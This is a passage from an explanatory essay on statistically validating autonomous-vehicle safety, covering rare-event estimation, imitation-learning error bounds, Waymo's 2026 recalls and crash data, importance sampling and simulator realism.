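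This works because each event in the log can be treated as if it came after the other 9,999. For 120 of the 10,000 events, no other event is of the same type, so each of those would have been new to engineers who had seen all the rest. The chance that the next event will be new to them should therefore also be about 120 in 10,000.

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future events come from the same distribution as those in the log, so an estimate from a summer log is unreliable for icy roads. It also gives harmless and deadly events the same weight. Finally, it depends on how engineers define types of events. If "mattress in the lane" and "sofa in the lane" each appear once in the log and engineers merge them into "furniture", fewer types appear only once, and the estimate falls even though the roads have not changed.

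Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the writing of UL 4600, is interested in how surprises are distributed more than in how many there are. Developers commonly drive a lot, fix whatever goes wrong and drive again. *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) argues that this stops working well if the surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that very rare types together make up a large share of the total. Two imaginary cities show the effect. In both, the car mishandles one event every 100,000 miles, and within each city all types of mishandled event are equally common.

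| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Average miles between surprises of any one type | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Surprises in 10 million test miles | about 100 | about 100 |
| Types found and fixed | 10 | about 100 |
| Surprises in the next 10 million miles | about 0 | about 100 |

In City A, the engineers see each type of surprise about ten times and fix them all. In City B, they work just as hard, and the rate falls by a tenth of one per cent. Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to distinguish the cities before fixing anything, because almost no type in City A appears only once in the log, while almost every type in City B does. Real roads presumably have some common surprises and many rare ones, so a developer would make rapid progress at first and then very little. Road testing also could not confirm a fix for something that happens once in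 10 billion miles.

Developers of end-to-end models can reasonably reply that Koopman's argument is strongest when each fix handles only one type. A network trained on a mattress in the lane may also get better at handling sofas, ladders and fridges. If each of the 100 fixes in City B also handled 500 related types, the rate would fall by half. Nobody knows how many related types a fix really handles, and retraining can also make the network worse in some situations.

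### Situations the model creates

A model trained by imitation also creates new situations itself, because its small errors carry the car away from what the recordings cover. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much this drift can worsen a model's performance.

They divide a drive into $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations that human drivers get into, the model chooses a different action from the human with probability $\varepsilon$. If each mistake did no lasting harm, mistakes would add at most $T\varepsilon$ to the expected cost of the drive. But a mistake can take the car into unfamiliar territory, and in the worst case every remaining step then costs 1. A first mistake at step $t$ costs up to $T-t+1$, and adding over all the steps at which it might happen gives at most

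$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;\varepsilon T^2.$$

Ross and Bagnell's bound is therefore

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the trained model and $\pi^*$ the human driver.

A one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has $T=600$ decisions. If the model deviates once in 10,000 decisions and its mistakes do no lasting harm, they add the equivalent of at most 0.06 fully bad steps to the drive on average. In the worst case, where the harm lasts for the rest of the drive, they add about 18. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and roughly quadruples the second.

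This is an upper limit, and a car that has drifted ten centimetres will usually steer back. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the number of recordings needed does not have to grow with the length of the drive if the total penalty for a drive is bounded, training uses a particular error measure, and the network can represent the human's policy. The last condition is hard to check for a human driver, who may have seen things the cameras did not record.

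Closed-loop training addresses the problem by letting the model drive during training. In one such method, DAgger, an expert then supplies the right actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) showed that a model trained this way makes, on average, roughly at most $uT\varepsilon'$ more bad steps than the expert. Here $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate in situations the model itself reaches, and $u$ is the most bad steps that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover with five bad steps, and the error rate is again one in 10,000, the limit for the one-minute drive is about 0.3 extra bad steps instead of 18. But if a mistake puts the car in the path of a lorry, no expert can recover, so $u$ may be nearly as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

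Neither DAgger nor reinforcement learning can teach the model about things that the simulator or the training roads don't contain.

The situations that testers need to cover depend on the model. A version that brakes earlier will more often have a car close behind it, and one that merges later will more often get close to the end of its lane. A list of scenarios that suited last month's network may therefore miss situations that this month's network leads the car into.

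### Waymo's freeway closures in 2026

Any list of driving situations would include freeway roadworks. Waymo changed its procedures after its cars drove into closed lanes in April 2026, and changed its software after it happened again in May, but its cars still drove into closed lanes in November.

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall filing that covers 3,871 vehicles, gives Waymo's account of the incidents that followed in spring. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn about and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove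 between cones into lanes where work was under way. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

These situations posed different problems, although a driver would call them all "roadworks". A company can find out about a planned closure and route its cars around it, but a car that meets cones has to work out for itself which lane they close. The filing also says the May entries could have happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better recognition would not help a car that recognised the zone and went in anyway to avoid another hazard.

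The fixes addressed both causes. According to NHTSA, the new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, according to the filing. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that passengers returned from late July, beginning in Phoenix. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo said that it was resuming service "including areas with construction".

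On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel.

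Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes and that Waymo had no final fix as of 28 November.

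Waymo had named the category by April at the latest, but a name like "freeway construction zone" covers many different cases. If eight features, such as the spacing of the cones, the position of the signs and the behaviour of the car ahead, can each take four values, there are 65,536 kinds of zone. If some of the May cars entered because they were avoiding another hazard, the failure required both the zone and the hazard, and a test on an otherwise empty road would not have triggered it. A Good-Turing estimate could also mislead here, because once a log contains two entries under "freeway construction zone", the type no longer counts as seen once, however unfamiliar the next zone may be.

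Two other Waymo recalls involve familiar situations in which the car responded at first and then did the wrong thing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed down but might not stop. Cars with either fault would have passed a test that checked only whether they react to school buses and floods.

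This doesn't prove that the summer's changes failed altogether. Waymo told Potter that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents" and that the one on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The cars may have entered fewer closures per mile after the update, but outsiders can't calculate the rate before or after it without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. Of the 16 entries described here from April, May and early November, 15 happened on three days, probably because several cars with the same software met the same closures. Counting them as 16 independent failures would greatly overstate the evidence.

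## Measuring rare failures on the road and in simulation

Nobody can list every driving situation, but testers can sample them by driving a car on ordinary roads. A car that drives for long enough meets common situations often and rare ones occasionally, and nobody has to describe them beforehand. Testers can then count its failures to estimate a failure rate with a margin of error. But the worst failures are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous sample.

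### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, calculated the distances. Suppose a car has a fixed probability $F$ of failing in any one mile, so that $R=1-F$ is its probability of getting through a mile without a failure. If the miles are independent, it gets through $n$ of them in a row with probability $R^n$. A tester who has seen $n$ failure-free miles can claim with confidence $C$ that the failure rate is below $F$ once this probability has dropped to $1-C$:

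$$R^n=1-C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet does no worse, the tester needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx\frac{-2.996}{-1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years. At this confidence level the answer for any rare failure is close to $3/F$, or three times the average distance between failures at the limit. If one death occurs during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two it is about 578 million.

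This only puts a ceiling on the rate. Estimating the rate itself takes much longer. If a fleet has $x$ failures, chance alone makes that count vary by about $\sqrt{x}$, so the relative margin of error is $z/\sqrt{x}$, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. A margin of $\delta$ therefore requires

$$x=\left(\frac{z}{\delta}\right)^2\ \text{failures},\qquad n=\frac{x}{\lambda}\ \text{miles},$$

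where $\lambda$ is the failure rate per mile. For a margin of 20 per cent, $x$ is 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Showing that a fleet is slightly safer than human drivers also takes a long time. If its true death rate is 20 per cent lower, the same approximation puts the distance needed at about 5 billion miles, and even then the fleet would fail the test about half the time by chance. Less serious harm is much easier to measure. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles are enough to establish that rate as the fleet's ceiling.

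### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers met this problem much earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems such as flight controls, whose probability of failure has to be around one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once in 10 billion hours on average. A tester would wait an average of over a million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would still be too few for a decent estimate of the failure rate.

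Developers can try to do better by extrapolating. They repeatedly test a program until it fails and fix the bug, then fit a curve to the falling failure rates to estimate the rate after the last fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on experimental data. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found similarly slow improvement in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

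Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 mph, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, some 2,700 times the failure rate in Butler and Finelli's example. Car fleets can also be much larger. Butler and Finelli assumed that budgets would rarely allow testing more than ten copies of a system at once, whereas Waymo has thousands of cars carrying paying passengers. This fleet has allowed Waymo to drive almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock thought impossible for a test fleet. But Waymo drove those miles among the public, so they could not have justified the decision to start driving there.

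### What Waymo's miles show about injuries

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes the difference between its crashes and those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The approximate counts follow from its figures:

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
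|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. If the human figure is right, even the last row, with only three crashes, is compatible with a true reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent.

The human crash rate is harder to estimate. In *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026), Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano says his team filters human crashes by vehicle type, road type and geography. The team uses police reports on passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. It then corrects for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises the human injury rate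 by nearly half. It does not apply such a correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

Waymo still can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. None of its five cities gets much snow. The comparison also doesn't cover freeways, where California barred the company's driverless cars in November.

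Waymo also counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle. This is fair in one sense, because police data leave out human drivers whose cars nothing touched. But it can miss harm that a robotaxi causes by stopping in a bad place. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a case from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101, where it was not qualified to drive, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV tried to get round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison would leave out this crash even if it had happened on a city street, because nothing touched the Waymo.

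The same article reviews 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit a person or vehicle and might plausibly share the blame. The review is reassuring about the cars' driving, although it relies mostly on Waymo's own descriptions. It can't replace a comparison of crash rates, because other drivers may hit a robotaxi more often if it brakes unexpectedly.

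### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, examined how many automated-car crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started with 1,692 reports from several companies between 2021 and 2024. Removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and other unsuitable cases left 736 crashes. The three researchers judged each crash from its description. Two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the rest. Only 22 per cent of the crashes met the standard, even counting the doubtful ones.

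This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 68 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The reduction for injury crashes is 81 per cent. Waymos were also much less likely to run into the car in front. Only three crashes involved cyclists, so the data are compatible with anything from 62 per cent fewer cyclist collisions than human drivers have to nearly four times as many.

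IIHS judged the crashes independently, but its study relies on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other operators don't publish enough data to calculate a comparable rate. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody on board, which reduces the number of people who can be hurt. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

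The overall injury reductions in the two analyses are almost identical, but their human benchmarks are quite different. These are injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

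In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes is about the right size to explain the gap. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is five times as high as IIHS's, probably because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's choice seems better for judging its cars, but the difference shows how much a percentage can depend on the benchmark.

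Comparing Waymo's rates with the lower IIHS benchmarks puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because Waymo's count includes any alleged injury, while the IIHS count of human crashes includes only those the police recorded. Waymo's rates are still 47 to 63 per cent lower. The evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes on city streets is therefore strong, but the exact size of the advantage is less certain.

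### What the miles show about deaths

If nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo in those 271.3 million miles, the formula from *Driving to Safety* would put the death rate below 1.10 per 100 million miles with 95 per cent confidence. That limit is slightly above the human rate of 1.09, and the confidence that the death rate is below 1.09 would be 94.8 per cent.

That human figure counts deaths across all American roads, while a fleet operator counts the crashes its vehicles were in, so the two aren't a good comparison. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer match. In the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, that would be strong evidence that they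 are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

At least two fatal crashes involving Waymos occurred within the 271.3 million miles. In January 2025, San Francisco had what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Another car had run into a Waymo waiting at a red light, according to an account reposted on SegmentFault. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it turned off the road to park, according to Understanding AI. The motorcyclist landed in front of another car and later died in hospital. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the period and cities those miles cover. Police said a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

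| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles (95% confidence) | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.32 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 2.86 | 15% |

With two fatal crashes, the upper limit is slightly above the human rate of 2.2, so the mileage is not quite enough to establish an advantage at 95 per cent confidence. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths separately.

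Leaving out both Waymo crashes because other people seem to have caused them would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor, since the 4,895 human involvements still include many drivers who did nothing wrong.

The 95 per cent reduction in the "serious injury or death" category shows a large fall in serious injuries but very little about deaths. Both fatal crashes should be among the three crashes that remain in that category, unless Waymo couldn't obtain the police report. Waymo may well prevent most deaths too, since its cars have no driver who might be drunk or speed for fun, but that is an argument about causes, and Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to confirm it. The title *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) is fair for deaths but too sceptical for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets.

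The calculation also assumes that every mile is independent and comes from the same kind of driving. Waymo chooses where its cars go, and almost half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. If slow streets have fewer fatal crashes, 2.2 is too high a benchmark. Littlewood warns that testers can't use a program's results in one environment to predict its reliability in another, so 92 million miles in Phoenix are weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive in Boston in January. The miles probably aren't independent either, since Waymo's freeway errors came in clusters.

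### When old miles count for new software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes make it hard to draw definite conclusions from the data. Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool versions, and even manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and more than a third date from the first half of 2026. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but someone deciding whether to release next week's version needs to know how safe that version is.

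Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after each fix and counting only the failure-free operation since then. The harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and the program's earlier record can't reveal a fault that the fix introduced. Developers rarely like this advice, because it discards most of their evidence.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows that a fix can also fail to work. The company said that all the affected cars had its corrective software by 17 November 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the update was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The number of miles had also grown, so more incidents need not mean a higher rate, but they do show that the fix left much of the problem in place.

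Littlewood's rule is easier to follow for injuries than for deaths. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo was driving almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would have about ten injury crashes at the company's average rate, compared with about 57 for human drivers by Waymo's benchmark. That would be enough to show a reduction of at least 70 per cent, so a fleet this large can check each version afresh for injuries. A month without deaths, however, would only show that the death rate is below 20 per 100 million miles, which is nine times the human rate.

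Some evidence can carry over if the developer shows where the versions behave differently. Suppose an old version has a failure rate $\lambda_{\text{old}}$, the new one drives differently in a fraction $d$ of miles, and its failure rate in those miles is $q$. New failures can only arise there, so

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}\le\lambda_{\text{old}}+d\,q.$$

If the versions differ in one mile in a thousand, the developer can establish that the added risk is below one failure per 100 million miles by showing that $q$ is below one in 100,000. Showing this takes about 300,000 failure-free miles on which the versions differ, instead of 300 million ordinary miles. Engineers can look for those miles by replaying old recordings through both versions and marking where the outputs differ.

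This works best when a change affects a separate part of the system, such as the code for choosing a pick-up point. Retraining an end-to-end model adjusts weights throughout the network, so its output may differ slightly in almost every frame. The developer has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore. A steering change of a tenth of a degree is usually harmless, but many such changes can add up to drift. The saving also requires a good estimate of the old failure rate.

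### Making failures happen more often

A simulator can run on thousands of computers at once and nobody gets hurt, but measuring rare failures by brute force still takes a lot of computing. Suppose a model fails in one simulated drive in a million, and a tester wants to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value. The formula for $x$ above, now with $z=1$, gives 100 failures, which would take about $10^8$ runs. If each run covers ten seconds and the simulator works at real-time speed, the runs would take nearly 32 years on one machine.

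Butler and Finelli found faster testing useful mainly for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly. A flight computer has to respond at least ten times a second, which leaves little to speed up. They also pointed out that someone has to judge whether each output is correct. A simulator can detect a collision automatically, but it still spends almost all its time on drives in which nothing happens.

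Importance sampling reduces this waste by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator than on the road, then correcting for the exaggeration. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of a simulated drive $x$ in real traffic, and let $g(x)$ be its probability under the tester's more dangerous sampler. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the model fails and 0 if it does not. The failure rate in real traffic is

$$p=\sum_x I(x)\,f(x)=\sum_x I(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,g(x).$$

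The second sum is an average over drives from the dangerous sampler, in which each failure counts with the weight $f(x)/g(x)$. After $N$ such drives, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

Suppose the model fails only when low sun, a wet road and a hidden pedestrian occur together. This happens in one drive in 10,000, and the model then fails once in a hundred times, so the overall failure rate is one in a million. The tester builds a sampler that always produces the combination and otherwise leaves the traffic as it was. Every drive gets a weight of 1/10,000. In $10^4$ runs the model fails about 100 times, and the estimate is

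$$\hat p=\frac{100}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=10^{-6}.$$

The tester gets the same precision from $10^4$ runs as from $10^8$ ordinary ones, which cuts the time on a single machine from 32 years to 28 hours.

But the tester had to know where the failures were. Suppose the model also fails in one real drive in a million because of reflective lorries, and the sampler produces that failure only once in 10 million runs. The tester will almost certainly never see it. The estimate will stay at one in a million when the true rate is two in a million, and the calculated margin of error won't account for the missed failure. If the failure does appear, its weight of 10 will raise the estimate to about one in a thousand. Mixing some ordinary traffic into the sampler limits the weights but doesn't make an unknown failure much easier to find.

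Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without requiring the tester to know where they are. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. A search algorithm, often a form of reinforcement learning, controls everything around the system under test. For a car, this might include a pedestrian's steps and the noise in the sensors. The algorithm earns a reward for causing a collision and a partial one for a near miss, and it loses points for each unlikely movement. In effect it looks for the sequence of disturbances that maximises

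$$\sum_t \log P(\text{disturbance}_t\mid\text{state}_t)$$

among those that end in a failure. The penalty matters, because an algorithm without one would quickly learn to make the pedestrian sprint under the wheels.

The search produces a plausible crash that engineers can study, but not a failure rate. The most likely path to a crash might have a probability of one in a trillion, while a billion similar paths, each a hundred times less likely, together have a probability of one in 100,000. If the search finds no crash, the model may be safe or the algorithm may have searched in the wrong place. For measurement, the search is probably most useful for choosing where an importance sampler should concentrate.

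Importance sampling is also difficult on long drives. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at every step, so if a sampler makes each of 100 steps just 10 per cent more likely than in real traffic, the combined factor is nearly 14,000. The weights then vary so much that a few drives dominate the estimate. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) addressed this by training the surrounding vehicles to carry out dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments and to drive normally the rest of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because so few moments affect whether a crash happens. Their method therefore removes the uneventful moments from the training data and connects the critical ones.

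Researchers tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. Their method estimated crash rates $10^3$ to $10^5$ times faster than ordinary testing. A speed-up of that size would reduce the 8.8 billion miles in *Driving to Safety* to between 88,000 and 8.8 million, which is quite practical. But the method corrects its estimates using the probability of each manoeuvre in normal traffic, so the estimates can be no more accurate than the traffic model that supplies those probabilities.

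### Whether the simulator is right

A simulated failure rate can be precise but wrong if the simulation doesn't match real driving conditions. In the example with the low sun and the hidden pedestrian, suppose the dangerous combination occurs in one real drive in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000. The true failure rate is then five in a million, but the tester reports one in a million with a standard error of 10 per cent. Running the simulator for longer reduces the standard error without correcting the estimate.

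Testers can estimate how common a combination of conditions is from recordings of real traffic, but they need many recordings. To record about 100 cases of a combination that occurs once in 10,000 drives, they need a million drives. For one that occurs once in 100 million, they need 10 billion, which brings back the original problem of needing too many drives. They can instead multiply the separate probabilities of low sun, rain and a hidden pedestrian, but these may not be independent, since people behave differently in the rain.

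The simulated car can also behave differently from the real one. If pedestrians look a little clearer in the simulator than through a dirty lens, the model might fail in one of 100 dangerous drives in simulation and three of 100 on the road. This matters especially for end-to-end models, because they respond directly to pixels. A modular planner can be tested on a list of objects, although this leaves out the perception module.

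Developers therefore increasingly use learned simulators, which are neural networks trained on recorded driving to generate sensor data and the movements of other road users. In February 2026 Waymo presented its World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates matching camera and lidar data, even for rare scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The realism of these scenes is the hardest to check because there are few or no recordings to compare them with. If developers train the simulator and the driving model on the same recordings, both may also have the same gaps.

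*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares pure simulation, two mixtures of real and virtual testing, and real driving. The researchers used a small physical vehicle with a camera and lidar, and tested both a modular system and an end-to-end one. Some failures appeared in one kind of test and not in another. More realistic images helped narrow the gap between simulated and real tests, but the experiment took place indoors, so the gaps it measured may not be the same size for a car in city traffic.

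Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tested a substitute for closed-loop simulation that needs less computation. The model responds to recorded views and to synthetic views from positions slightly off the recorded path. Its scores on this test explained about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 per cent for the best earlier open-loop method. This makes the test useful for choosing between models. However, the closed-loop scores also came from a simulator, and ranking models well doesn't establish how often any of them would crash.

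Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This supports the idea that Waymo's cars avoid common human errors. But a collection of human crashes can't include situations that only a robotaxi would get into, such as the stop on US 101.

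A direct way to check a simulator is to recreate failures that happened on the road. If a company reconstructs 20 of them and the simulated car fails in all 20, the formula at the start of this section, with $C=0.95$ and $n=20$, gives $R=0.05^{1/20}=0.86$. The company can then claim with 95 per cent confidence that the simulator would reproduce at least 86 per cent of such failures. It would also need to check for the opposite error, crashes that happen only in simulation, by recreating a sample of the simulator's crashes with the real car on a test track. The 20 road failures have to be new to the engineers, because a simulator tuned to reproduce known crashes faces a much easier test.

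Luo and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation*. They run the same tests in reality and in simulation, and use the average difference between the two to correct the simulator's result. Let $\bar y$ be the average result of the real tests, $\bar x$ the average of their simulated twins, and $\mu$ the average over a very large number of further simulations. The corrected estimate is

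$$\hat y=\bar y-\beta(\bar x-\mu),$$

where $\beta$ expresses how strongly real results change with simulated ones. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two, the best choice of $\beta$ multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$. With a correlation of 0.9, the tester needs only 19 per cent as many real tests for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 75 per cent.

With this method, the tester doesn't have to trust the simulator. A simulator whose results correlate poorly with real ones saves little work, but it doesn't bias the estimate, provided the real tests are a fair sample. The method could save a great deal of driving when measuring braking distances or passenger comfort. It helps much less with fatal crashes, because the paired tests have to include real failures before anyone can measure how well the simulator predicts them.

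A company could also publish a simulated crash rate before it enters a new city, so that others can compare it with the actual rate. If the company predicted ten injury crashes in the first 15 million miles, chance would usually produce between 4 and 17, so 30 would show that the simulator, the traffic model or both were wrong. The same mileage would almost never reveal a wrong prediction about deaths unless the prediction was off by a very large factor.

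## Why passing one test does not imply passing similar ones

Engineers rarely test a product in every condition it will meet. A lift cable that holds ten tonnes does not need a separate test at five. If car developers could reason this way, they would show that the car passes the hardest version of each situation and skip the easier ones. Draft UN guidance lets assessors choose scenarios at the edge of a car's operational design domain, and a pass there would be much more useful if it implied that the car would also pass scenarios well inside the domain.

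A cable that holds a heavy load will also hold a lighter one, because a lighter load always causes less stress. An end-to-end driving model computes a new action from each new set of images, and nothing in its training guarantees that it will do better when the situation gets easier.

### Rationality and determinacy

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) names two properties that a driving system needs before testers can infer from one passed test that it would pass similar ones. A system is rational if passing a test means that it would also pass every easier version. A car that merges safely ahead of a lorry 40 metres away should also merge safely when the lorry is 60 metres away. A system is determinate if passing a manoeuvre from the start means that it would also pass from any point along the way. A car that brakes from 100 km/h goes through 80 km/h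 as it slows, so a test that starts at 80 km/h with the same distance left should end the same way. Many test methods rely on an unstated assumption of rationality, as *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) also points out.

Formally, a test $t=(q_0,s_0,\dots,s_n)$ fixes the car's initial state $q_0$ and the states $s_0,\dots,s_n$ of everything around it. Let $\mathrm{Safe}(t)$ be the set of all safe responses within the car's physical limits. A test $t'$ is no harder than $t$ if every response that is safe in $t$ is also safe in $t'$. Rationality is then the rule

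$$\text{pass}(t)\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{Safe}(t)\subseteq\mathrm{Safe}(t')\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{pass}(t').$$

For determinacy, let $\mathrm{pol}$ be the function that turns a test into the car's sequence of states. If $\mathrm{pol}(q_0,s_0,\dots,s_n)=q_0,\dots,q_n$, then for every $i$

$$\mathrm{pol}(q_i,s_i,\dots,s_n)=q_i,\dots,q_n.$$

A program can be deterministic without being determinate. For example, it may do exactly the same thing every time it starts from a given speed, but brake more gently from 80 km/h than from 100 km/h.

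### The hardest merge that is still safe

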